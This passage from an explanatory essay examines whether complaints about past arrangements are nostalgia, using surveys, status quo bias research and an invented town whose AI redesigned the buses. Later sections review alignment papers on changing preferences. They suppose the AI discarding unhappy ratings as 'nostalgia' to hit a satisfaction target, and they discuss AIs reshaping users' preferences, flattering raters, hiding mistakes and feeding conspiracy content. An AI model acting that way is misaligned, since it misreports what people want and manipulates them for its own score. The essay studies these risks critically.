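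Pew's trend can't be used to answer the question either, because its snapshots of the public don't show how any one person's view changed. Suppose half of all adults start using chatbots and the share of them who are concerned falls from 50% to 40%, while among the other half it rises from 50% to 60%. The national figure stays at 50%, even though many users have got used to AI. Detecting that would require following the same people over time, as the German studies of marriage and unemployment did.

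The surveys also mix dissatisfaction with AI now and fear of what it will do later. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of American adults say chatbots help their productivity and only 5% say they hurt it. Just under half of adults use chatbots, so the 30% is about six in ten users. But 40% of adults expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and 16% expected it to be positive. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Jordan Lippert, 2026) reports similar pessimism about jobs and inequality in Pew's survey of 37 countries.

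Gallup had the same difficulty when it tested its questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho report that people's current feelings about AI didn't always match their expectations, and that some worried more about others than about themselves. One British participant wasn't very worried personally but was worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. Participants also resisted choosing between "hopeful" and "worried", so Gallup decided to ask about each feeling separately.

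A worker who fears losing her job in ten years isn't complaining about today's chatbot, so getting used to it is no reason for her to stop worrying. Pew's 52% can include an office worker who loves the tool but expects it to replace her, and a colleague who hates it but uses it because everyone else at work does. The colleague may be in the same position as the TikTok users. To find out, a survey would have to ask whether she would rather nobody had the tool.

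## When is a preference for the past a mistake?

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that office workers miss the days before generative AI, citing a survey by the consulting firm Adaptavist of 2,500 knowledge workers in the UK, the US, Canada, Germany and Spain. *Many workers would remove generative AI, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 65% regularly feel nostalgic for how work operated before, but only 30% said they preferred that period. So at least 35% miss the old way of working without preferring it.

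Some of the coverage missed this distinction. ITPro's *Two-thirds of workers are so fed up with ‘AI slop’* reports at one point that 65% preferred the pre-AI era, and the headline of OODA Loop's *65% of employees would love to roll back workplace AI* presents the same answers as a wish to undo the change. An AI that relied on either article would count more than twice as many objectors as there were.

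Nostalgia is a kind of feeling that can't be true or false. Someone can miss her damp first flat without wanting to live there again. But judging that things were better means comparing two periods, and a person can be wrong about either. Since 67% of the same workers wanted their employer to use more AI, at least 32% must want more AI while feeling nostalgic for the time before it, and they aren't necessarily confused. The 40% of bus riders who say the old service was better have made a judgement, and the AI can reasonably ask whether it is correct.

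### Holidays and whole lives

Some events do seem better in memory than they did at the time. In *Temporal Adjustments in the evaluation of events*, Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997) studied people before, during and after a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week bicycle tour of California. In all three studies, people expected to enjoy the event more than they did, and later remembered it as better than they had found it. During the event they had more negative thoughts, apparently because of distractions, disappointment and a less positive view of themselves. Within days of its end, their evaluations were much more positive.

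A rider who compares the two bus networks is judging the old one from memory and the new one from this morning's ride. If she has forgotten the old network's small annoyances, the comparison unfairly favours it. But evidence from holidays may not apply to commuting, because a holiday is short and people choose it partly for the memories. The later rating also isn't obviously the wrong one. A cyclist who was fed up on a wet Tuesday and now treasures the whole tour may have put the rain in proportion. She misremembers how she felt on Tuesday, but she may still be right that the tour was worth doing.

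Over longer periods, memory can err in the other direction. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik's *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022) used British, German and French surveys to compare how satisfied people remembered being with how satisfied they had said they were at the time. On average, people remembered the past as worse than they had rated it, much as the breast cancer patients in the previous section did. But happy people exaggerated how much their lives had improved, while unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had got worse.

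The AI's unhappiest riders are the most likely to overrate the old buses, but the new buses may have made them unhappy. Riders who say everything has improved may be misremembering too.

### Are people getting less kind?

The largest body of evidence on mistaken comparisons with the past is about morals. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) gathered 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality had changed, put to a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had declined. Results were similar for 58 questions put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries. Americans reported decline about as often in 1949 as in 2019.

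The psychologists then asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.91 for people in 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Older respondents saw the same decline per year as younger ones, and saw more decline overall only because they were looking back over more years.

Mastroianni and Gilbert tested whether morality had declined using surveys that had asked people about the present, such as whether they had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. They found 107 such questions, each asked at least twice and at least ten years apart, with 4.5 million American respondents between 1965 and 2020. If people had been getting steadily nastier, each decade's respondents should have described worse treatment than the previous decade's, but the answers barely changed.

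Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that the illusion of moral decline arises because people hear mostly bad news about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and because bad memories fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones, which makes the past look good. If so, the illusion should weaken or vanish when people think about those they know, or about times they can't remember. Both predictions held. Respondents thought that the people they knew had become slightly better since 2005, and they saw no decline before their own birth. They rated the people of their birth year 5.13 and those of 20 years earlier 5.14. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that these results make their explanation a candidate but don't show that it is the cause.

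The most detailed criticism, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, points out that most of the questions about the present cover only about 2000 to 2015, which isn't what people usually mean by the good old days. The only series that goes back to the 1960s is about whether people are afraid to walk alone near home at night. The share who said they were hardly changed, from 34% to 37%, although the violent crime rate rose about two and a half times.

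The post also questions the statistics, and here a short calculation supports it. Mastroianni and Gilbert treat a trend as negligible partly because the year of the survey explains so little of the variation in answers, on average less than 0.3%. But the share of Americans who think most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over some 50 years. If the fall was steady, then

share explained = (yearly change)² × variance of year ÷ variance of answers

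= 0.003² × 208 ÷ 0.234 ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8%. That figure sounds tiny because people disagree so much within any one year, yet it describes a loss of trust by about one adult in seven. A trend can pass this test for stability and still be large enough for people to notice.

Another possible explanation for what people say is that each generation learns its moral standards when young and then correctly observes the world drifting away from them. Someone raised in 1940 to value churchgoing and chastity would find less of both in 2020, and she would be remembering the past accurately. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which compares ratings from the early 2000s with recent ones in more than 20 societies, makes such drift more plausible. Some declines may also be real. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* combined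 earlier studies and found that empathy among these students fell between 2009 and 2019.

People would probably say everyday kindness had declined whether or not it had. It is less certain that they are wrong, and the AI should be careful about trying to change their minds. Researchers have already started trying to do so. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talk with a language model built from text written before 1930, to see whether this changes their belief in moral decline. The experiment presupposes that the belief is an illusion.

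The exceptions are the most useful part of the research for the bus riders. A complaint like "People have no manners on the bus these days" would be popular in any decade. But "The driver on my morning bus no longer waits for me" is about someone the rider sees every day, and the illusion doesn't seem to extend to people we see that often.

### Preferring what already exists

People can also remember the past accurately and still favour it for a bad reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs.

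In one of their examples, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers were used to a much more reliable supply than others.

| Customers used to | Chose what they already had | Chose what the other group had |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, dearer supply | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Unreliable, cheaper supply | 58.3% | 5.8% |

It is unlikely that each group happened to have the supply that suited it. Part of the pattern has innocent explanations (a household with frequent power cuts may already own a generator), but Bostrom and Ord note that other experiments have ruled out many such explanations. For example, people are more likely to choose an investment when the experimenter merely describes it as the one they already hold, even if switching costs almost nothing.

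Part of the cause seems to be that people give losses more weight than equal gains. In a well-known experiment, respondents were asked to imagine a disease that threatened 600 people. When they were told that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When the same programme was described in terms of the 400 who would die, only 22% preferred it. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so anyone who gives the losses too much weight will tend to oppose change.

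This bias could explain much of the anger in the first month of the new bus network. It is a poor explanation for a complaint made two years later, because by then both the bias and habit should favour the new network.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect this bias in arguments about enhancing human intelligence. Many people think that raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, and nearly all of them think that lowering it would also be harmful. They must therefore believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it, which would be a surprising coincidence.

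The test generalises this:

1. Take a quantity that someone thinks it would be bad to change in one direction.
2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would be good.
3. If she thinks that this would be bad too, ask her why the present level can't be improved on.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

Suppose the AI moved the town's bus stops from 300 metres apart to 450, and a rider objects. The AI asks whether she would have liked them 200 metres apart, and she says no, because the bus would stop too often. If she has no reason to think 300 metres was better than either alternative, her preference for the old spacing may be a mistake.

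There may be a good answer. Closer stops mean less walking but a slower bus. Suppose her trip is 4 kilometres, each stop adds 20 seconds, and people live and work at random points along the street, so the average walk at each end is a quarter of the distance between stops. The table gives the total minutes spent walking and lost at stops, for someone who walks 80 metres a minute and for someone with a bad knee who walks 30.

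| Distance between stops | Ordinary walker | Rider with a bad knee |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 300 m | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| 450 m | 5.8 | 10.5 |

The ordinary walker is better off with the new stops, so if he objects both to them and to closer ones, he needs some other reason. But the old spacing was the best of the three for the rider with the bad knee, and her knee is a sufficient answer to the challenge.

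The test therefore works best as a way to start a conversation. It shifts the burden of proof to the person objecting, who can fail to meet it because she explains herself badly rather than because she is biased. Some objectors disliked the old level too. Bostrom and Ord observe that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes giving parents more control over their children's traits, seems to want parents to have less control than they have now, so his view may pass the test. A rider who always thought the stops were too far apart would pass for the same reason.

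The test also works only for a quantity that can go up or down, such as the distance between stops. The company of the neighbours on route 12 isn't one in any useful sense. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less telling for very large changes, because it is less of a coincidence if the best level lies somewhere within a wide range.

### The double reversal test

Someone might reply that the present level isn't ideal, but that changing it would be too costly or risky. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to address this objection, which they explain with a story.

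Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect, so surely people should take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were at the start. Nearly everyone would say it would be wrong to poison the water again to prevent this. They therefore think the higher intelligence is worth having, even with its drawbacks and risks, which gives them a strong reason to favour the treatment even if there had never been any poison.

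People use "the status quo" to mean both the present level and whatever happens if nobody interferes. The story works by separating these two meanings, which conflict in its second half.

The test is less convincing for buses. Suppose long roadworks are about to slow every bus by six minutes, and the town adopts the AI's new routes to compensate. When the roadworks end, hardly anyone would want the old routes back just to stop journeys from getting faster. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, the town should have adopted the new routes even without the roadworks.

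But by then the riders have already changed doctors, moved flats and lost touch with the people they used to sit beside. Keeping the new routes causes no further disruption, so their answer doesn't show that the switch was worth the disruption it caused. In the story of the poison, by contrast, the treatment itself is harmless, and any difficulties of adjusting to a cleverer population arise only once the poison is gone, so the second decision takes them into account. The double reversal test therefore can't settle complaints about the disruption caused by making the change.

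### Good reasons to keep things as they are

Bostrom and Ord agree that transition costs can justify keeping a worse system, and they mention America's reluctance to go metric. They add that these costs come once while the benefits last. This argument works better for a country than for a person. If new routes save a rider 3 minutes on each of 400 trips a year, she gains 20 hours a year. If she spent 60 hours rearranging her life around them, she breaks even after three years, which may be too long if she is 84, and riders whose trips got longer never break even.

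They argue that an uncertain change may turn out better than expected as well as worse. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to stay put only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. However, some changes are much easier to make than to undo. The town can keep its old network and still adopt the new one next year, but it can't easily go back once it has sold the depot and let the drivers go. Waiting can then be sensible even for someone who thinks the new network is probably better.

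The old level may also be good for a reason that nobody remembers. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution has probably tuned the size of the human heart, and that anyone who wants to change it therefore has the burden of proof. There is a similar but weaker reason to keep a bus network that planners have adjusted for 40 years in response to complaints. That reason no longer applies where conditions have changed, for instance if a stop served a clinic that has since closed.

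These replies all treat the old arrangement as a means to something else. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that it can be fully rational to favour the status quo simply because it is the status quo. If a preference is irrational only when it conflicts with the person's other attitudes, he thinks there is no plausible way to show that this one is irrational. If preferences must also fit objective reasons, there may be reasons to favour valuable things that already exist.

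Nebel's view is compatible with much of what Bostrom and Ord say, because they are criticising mistaken judgements about which outcome is better overall. They accept that an attachment may be neither rational nor irrational, and that people's feelings count among the consequences of a change. A rider who persuades herself that the old bus was faster has made an error, but it isn't obvious that she has made one if she knows it was slower and wants it anyway.

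The idea that existing things have a special claim comes from G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher who was conservative on this point. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argues that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something more valuable. He thinks someone who would always make the swap doesn't properly value the thing itself, only the value it contains. He also describes a more personal attachment to an eraser he had used for decades, which he would have hated to lose even in exchange for another just as worn and dingy.

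Cohen accepts that a replacement can be good enough to justify giving up what people have, and he doesn't extend his conservatism to injustice. If the old bus service left the night-shift cleaners stranded, its age doesn't justify keeping it.

His argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that preferring an inferior old thing must be a mistake. But it helps people who objected before the change more than people who want to reverse it. Once the town has scrapped route 12 and its passengers have scattered, nothing is left to preserve. A new route 12 with different people on it would be a replica, and by then the new network may have its own regular passengers who would lose out if the old route came back.

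### What do the office workers miss?

Adaptavist's *Tackling the AI-driven ‘white-collar exodus’* reports several kinds of complaint from workers, some of which could be checked against records. In its survey, 42% said they spend more time checking AI output than the tools save them, but 73% said AI makes them more efficient, so at least 15% must have said both.

Some of them may have answered carelessly, but both statements can be true of an office as a whole. One person can save time by producing a report in ten minutes while a colleague loses time finding the errors in it. Fifty-two percent of the workers regularly correct AI-generated work from colleagues. If an employer's AI timed only the writing, it would conclude that the complainers were nostalgic. It would also have to time the checking and compare the total with the time similar work took before AI.

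Emma Jacobs wrote about the survey in a Financial Times column, published in Arabic as *لماذا يشعر الموظفون بالحنين إلى الحياة قبل الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (Jacobs, 2026). She thinks the complaints ring true, and she mentions lawyers reprimanded for citing cases that didn't exist. She also describes research in which AI improved people's ideas but made them more alike. So a worker who says that creativity has suffered may be right about the variety of ideas and wrong about their quality.

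Jacobs also warns against a rosy view of the past. Film studios and publishers turned out formulaic work long before AI, and junior bankers and lawyers learned their trade by doing the same dull task over and over. She wonders whether senior managers who defend that kind of training really just miss their youth. Perhaps some do, but nostalgia can't fully explain why workers prefer the past. Standard-Examiner's *The workplace AI paradox* notes that the youngest workers were the most likely to say they preferred working life before AI, and 40% of Gen Z and millennial workers would remove generative AI from the world, compared with 29% of baby boomers. Many of the youngest can barely have worked in an office without it, so their preference can hardly come from a flattering memory. It may come from what older colleagues tell them, or from what they dislike about the present.

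The table separates what an AI could check from what it couldn't.

| Complaint | What could check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Checking takes longer than it saves" | Timed records of similar tasks, then and now, including colleagues' time | Whether checking is a worse way to spend the hour |
| "There are more mistakes" | Samples from both periods, examined equally carefully | How much each kind of mistake matters |
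| "Everyone's ideas are the same" | Comparison of documents from both periods | Whether variety is worth more than a better average |
| "I have lost my craft" | Tests of what she can still do unaided | What it was worth to her to do it |

The second row can be misleading. If people now look harder for errors because they distrust AI, they will find more even if the work hasn't got worse. The AI would need to check old documents from the archive just as strictly.

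Records can't settle Ines's complaint that she has lost the best part of her day, which was scheduling 40 buses over one narrow bridge. An AI can confirm that she did this work and no longer does, but it can't look up what the work was worth. That doesn't give it a reason to treat her loss as imaginary. It can still learn more by asking her to be specific, or by checking whether people in her position turn down easier jobs to keep doing such work.

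A remark about the past can also be an objection to how the change happened. In *AI has lots of people digging out their iPods* (Boles, 2026), the technology analyst Sara Watson says that people object to having AI added to all their devices without their consent. She adds that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines, were resisting the loss of their jobs and social support rather than the machines. Checking time sheets wouldn't resolve either complaint.

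### What would show that a complaint is nostalgic?

Before calling a rider's complaint nostalgic, meaning that the rider remembers the past as better than it was, the AI needs either ratings that riders gave at the time or measurements of the same thing then and now.

Suppose the town asked 500 riders to rate the old buses while they were still running, and the average was 6.3 out of 10. Today the same riders remember the old buses as a 7.0 on average and rate the new ones 5.6. Unless they now use the scale differently, half of the apparent 1.4-point drop comes from remembering the old buses too favorably. The other half is real, because as a group they did like the old buses more than they like the new ones.

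A general bias in how people remember the past can't refute a particular complaint, because a small bias doesn't explain away a large decline. To discount a complaint, the AI has to know roughly how large the bias is in similar cases and in which direction it runs, since people sometimes remember the past as worse than it was. Even then, the AI knows only the average bias, and the person complaining may remember accurately.

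Measurements can settle narrower claims. If she says that the old bus was never late and the logs show that it was late one day in five, the AI can tell her she is mistaken. She may reply that she had forgotten the delays but would still rather have the old bus, and the logs are not evidence that this preference is a mistake.

If the town kept no logs and asked nobody at the time, the AI doesn't know whether she remembers the past as better than it was. She isn't to blame for the missing records, and a study of cyclists in California can't replace them.

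## What changes when the AI judging a complaint helped cause it?

The AI in the invented town designed the new bus network, and it also decides which of the unhappy 40% are nostalgic, which will get used to the change and which have really lost something. This is a conflict of interest because every complaint it classes as nostalgia makes its own network look better. Human planners have the same conflict. Winnipeg's officials, for example, answered complaints about a network their own department had designed. But a rider in Winnipeg could go to a reporter with no stake in the design, while the invented town may let its AI sort every complaint before any person reads it.

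The conflict gets worse if the town scores the AI on rider satisfaction. Suppose 60 of 100 riders give the new network 8 out of 10 and the other 40 give it 3, for an average of 6, and the town has set a target of 7. The AI could reach the target by running better buses, or by classing 25 of the 40 unhappy answers as nostalgia and leaving them out, since the remaining 75 would average 7. It could discard those answers without malice. If its training rewarded a higher average, it may have learned to define nostalgia broadly.

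The AI may also raise the score more slowly, by changing what riders want from a bus. It can do this because it answers their questions, suggests their trips and decides which alternatives they hear about. Next year's ratings would then partly measure the AI's influence on riders.

### A model of people who change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced a formal model of this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that learns from rewards. At each step, the AI takes an action *a* in state *s*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. A reward function *R(s, a, s′)* scores the step. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over *H* steps. The reward function stays the same throughout, which amounts to assuming that people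 never change their minds.

Their dynamic-reward version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. One transition rule now governs both the world and the person:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

A single action can therefore both move a bus stop and change how a rider feels about bus stops. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same person can score the same step differently at different times. She can also score situations in which her mind would be different. For example, someone sober can have firm views about what her friends should do when she is drunk.

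Each θ has a best policy. Sometimes the same policy is best under every θ the person could come to have, and then it doesn't matter which θ the AI uses. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Someone must then decide whose evaluation counts, because a better calculation can't settle the question.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. He scores each step as follows:

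| | The AI shows him conspiracy theories | The AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob with his original outlook** | −100 | +10 |
| **Bob as a believer** | +100 | −100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer, but the believer always wants to see it, so no policy is best for both.

Suppose the AI scores each step by the outlook Bob has at that moment, which sounds respectful. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points, and each later one earns 100, because by then he is a believer. Over *H* steps the total is

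−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Leaving Bob alone earns the AI 10 points per step, or 10H over H steps. Influencing him would earn 0 points over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but 100 compared with 30 over three steps, and 800 compared with 100 over ten. An AI that looks more than two steps ahead will therefore influence him. It counts his objection only once, because he no longer objects by the second step.

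Carroll and colleagues argue that if Bob scored becoming a conspiracy theorist at −10,000 instead of −100 to reflect his dread of it, the believer could raise his own scores to protect his way of life, and the two Bobs would go on answering each other with more extreme scores forever. Adding up their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which is doubtful, since the meaning of even one bus rider's 8 can change in two years.

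### Imposing a change and waiting

"Impose it and wait until they are used to it" has the same structure. Suppose riders score the old network at 0, the first year of the new one at −6 and each later year at +1. The total over *H* years is

−6 + (H − 1) = H − 7,

so the new network comes out ahead from the eighth year. If the first year were ten times as bad, it would still come out ahead eventually, in the 62nd year. The anger is a one-off cost, and any lasting gain will outweigh it if the AI looks far enough ahead.

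Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible outlooks, where the change from one to the other is predictable and permanent. If she would score her life higher on average after the change than she ever could without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to cause the change. This holds however strongly she objects at first and whatever the reason for her later approval. The riders' +1 might come from better buses or from lower expectations.

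However, the same calculation describes changes that people are right to welcome. In another example from the paper, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but would at least hesitate to say the same about Diana. Her scores are identical to Bob's, though, so the mathematics can't distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may depend on facts the model leaves out.

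So neither a positive total nor a resemblance to Bob's case is enough to settle whether the AI's network is justified. The AI is more likely to make the mistake of relying on the total, because it gains from treating its riders as cases like Diana's.

### Which Alice should the AI obey?

In another example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any of her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food, so it has to disobey either her earlier instruction or her later one.

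If it obeys the first one, it holds her to a decision she may have good reasons to revise, perhaps because the health problem has cleared up. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In Bob's case, if he was already a believer when the AI learned his preferences, an AI that serves those preferences will keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and will convert him back if he stops believing. Asking him again every year may not help, because as long as the influence works, he will ask for more of it.

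Even if an AI judges by people's initial preferences, they may not keep those preferences. In an example drawn from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become one and keep encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

If the assistant instead aims to satisfy Alice as she will be at the end, it has a reason to shape who she becomes. It might learn that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than reminding her to eat vegetables. She would end up eating badly without guilt and sincerely approving of the assistant's help, an outcome that would have horrified her at the beginning.

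Ten steps of Bob's example show how much depends on the choice:

| Whose evaluation counts | Total if the AI influences Bob | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | +100 |
| Bob's at each step | +800 | +100 |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 | +100 |

Judging by the preferences people end up with is the most dangerous approach, because their original objection drops out completely. An AI judged this way can benefit from influencing those preferences even over a single step. People usually defend unpopular reforms the same way, by saying that everyone was glad of them afterwards.

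These are simplified versions of methods that companies already use. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to judging by the current preference. They compare the usual chatbot training, in which people rate finished answers, to judging by the final preference, because a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding a mistake.

### Eight rules, and what each does to Bob

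Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules for what an AI should aim at when preferences change.

| Rule | Evaluation that counts | Does Bob see conspiracy theories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Only if he starts as a believer | Locks people in |
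| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | No | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her outlook develops | No | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | The current one, looking one step ahead | Only if he is already a believer | Misses delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to pick it |
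| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | No | Inaction may be the only option left |

The last rule, their own proposal, allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be made better for one version of her without becoming worse for another.

They find that every rule either permits undesirable influence in some case or is too cautious to be very useful. Diana's case shows why this is hard to avoid. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that protects him from conspiracy theories also leaves her on the couch, unless someone picks the correct evaluation separately for each case.

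Shortening the AI's planning horizon isn't a general solution either. It can make a slow conversion impossible or not worthwhile. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and only later makes users distrust what they see, so an AI that plans one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Several of the rules also compare the AI's plan with doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard to define. Two years after the bus network switched, the AI could say that keeping its new routes counts as doing nothing and that bringing back route 12 would be an intervention. It would then never have to justify the new routes, because it would be comparing them with themselves. A fairer baseline is the town as it would have been if the AI had never redrawn anything. Nobody can observe that baseline, and the AI shouldn't be the one to estimate it.

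### Approval after the fact

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD is too cautious, since inaction always passes its test and would often be what it recommends. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want to limit it. Their proposal is that an AI should try to improve people's well-being within several constraints, one of which requires retrospective endorsement:

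J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

Here τ is everything that happened up to time *T*, and θ_T is the person's outlook at that time. D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with τ when she looks back on it, and ε_refl is how much dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened.

This constraint would catch Derek's AI, because Derek regrets becoming a poet, but not Alice's, because she approves. It also seems to handle adaptive preferences badly, a problem Kanwal and Tran don't discuss under that name. Jayamma would pass, because being used to something is enough to keep D_refl low. So would Paul, the timetable planner with few alternatives, if he told the town after two years that he was happy at home.

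The AI could also lower D_refl without changing anyone's mind. If the town has sold the depot, the old network is no longer a readily available revision, so riders who miss it may not count as dissatisfied. Since the test applies at time *T*, whoever chooses *T* can strongly influence the result. An AI that expects anger to last 18 months can hold its survey in month 24. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a longer window. That would help with the timing but not with adaptation.

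Two of the other constraints offer some protection. Bounded influence limits how far a person's preferences can diverge under the AI's policy from how they would have developed under a baseline policy, both in total and at each step. Epistemic integrity forbids the AI to increase factual errors in the beliefs that a person's preferences depend on. The AI would break this constraint if it persuaded riders that the old buses were always late when they weren't.

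Neither constraint rules out ordinary resignation. People can lower their expectations slowly, in small steps and with accurate beliefs, as Jayamma may have done. Kanwal and Tran also accept that limiting influence can be wrong where existing preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction, because the baseline is then part of the problem. They leave open how to measure dissatisfaction and how much of it to tolerate. In the town, those choices would determine whether the network passed, so the AI shouldn't make them.

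### When old preferences hold people back

An AI can also influence people by sticking to what they used to want. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running picture of its user's values, and this picture pulls her back towards her own past. Meanwhile the surroundings change, and she learns from them. If they drift at a steady speed *v*, she ends up trailing behind them by

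v × (α + λ) / (λw),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she learns. With their default settings of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she trails by 20v with no pull at all, by 40v when α is 0.1, and by 120v when α is 0.5. Faster updating helps. With λ at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the lag is only 24v.

People in the model can also fall into a trust trap, where they keep using an assistant as long as it seems to match their values, even if both have lost touch with the world. After a large simulated shock, people with a weak pull recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull stayed stuck and kept using their assistants. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, makes the trap harder to escape because it hides the mismatch.

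An AI could prolong the nostalgia behind a complaint as well as dismiss it. A trip planner that still treats a rider as someone who loves route 12, and keeps mentioning it, might keep her unhappy for years longer.

But it doesn't follow from the model that she ought to adapt. The model assumes that people's surroundings determine which values serve them best, so adapting to those surroundings counts as a gain by definition. In the town, the AI built the surroundings, so by this standard riders would do best to want whatever it gave them.

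*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a different objection to relying on old preferences: an AI's own work can change what the old words mean. Once millions of people write with AI, it becomes an ethical question whether a person wrote a text, and that question hardly existed when developers collected their data on honesty. Likewise, a town that asked its riders in advance whether they wanted "reliable" buses can't tell from their answers whether a route the AI redraws every week would count as reliable.

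The opposite worry is that AI systems pay too much attention to the present. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review article, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that training on immediate ratings misses harm that builds up slowly. One study they cite followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A doctor who complains in the first month that she is losing her skill might be right long before any rating shows it.

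Their remedy is to aim at long-term well-being, which they acknowledge raises questions of paternalism. This aim could also make the conflict of interest worse, because an AI that must look beyond immediate ratings can answer every complaint by saying that the person will be better off in the end.

### How people came to change their minds

If neither people's earlier preferences nor their later ones can settle the matter, we can ask how those preferences changed. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI should not cause the illegitimate changes or prevent the legitimate ones.

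The researcher Nora Ammann has proposed judging whether a change in values is legitimate by the process that produced it, setting aside whether the new values are good. Suppose a man who finds jazz boring suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz too, but after joining a cult that reveres it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Only the man's change seems legitimate. On Ammann's account, the main reason is that he directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point.

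Someone who falls in love with jazz because a recommender system kept playing it to her is somewhere between coercion and deliberate change. She didn't set out to change, and a company designed the system to hold her attention. The influence may also be covert in Colburn's sense, if her new taste depends on her not knowing about the influence. Ammann treats self-determination as a starting point and accepts that it won't settle every case.

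An obvious difficulty for the account is that some good changes can't be stopped halfway. New parents often come to care about different things, and they can't undo having a child if they dislike how they are changing. But most of them did choose to become parents.

Ammann's test helps with retrospective endorsement because it gives a reason to trust some approval more than others. If the town voted for the new network, kept the depot for two years and let riders call a second vote at any time, their later contentment would be fairly good evidence. If the AI switched the network overnight and sold the depot, the same contentment would be much weaker evidence, since it might only be habit. The test would also count against an AI that kept the old network forever to protect riders' 2026 preferences, if that stopped them from finding out that they preferred something else.

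### Does AI change what people think?

Several experiments have found that AI can change people's minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the language model GPT-4, given basic facts about the people it was debating, was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome that second result, which is Bob's example in reverse, but it is still evidence that AI can persuade.

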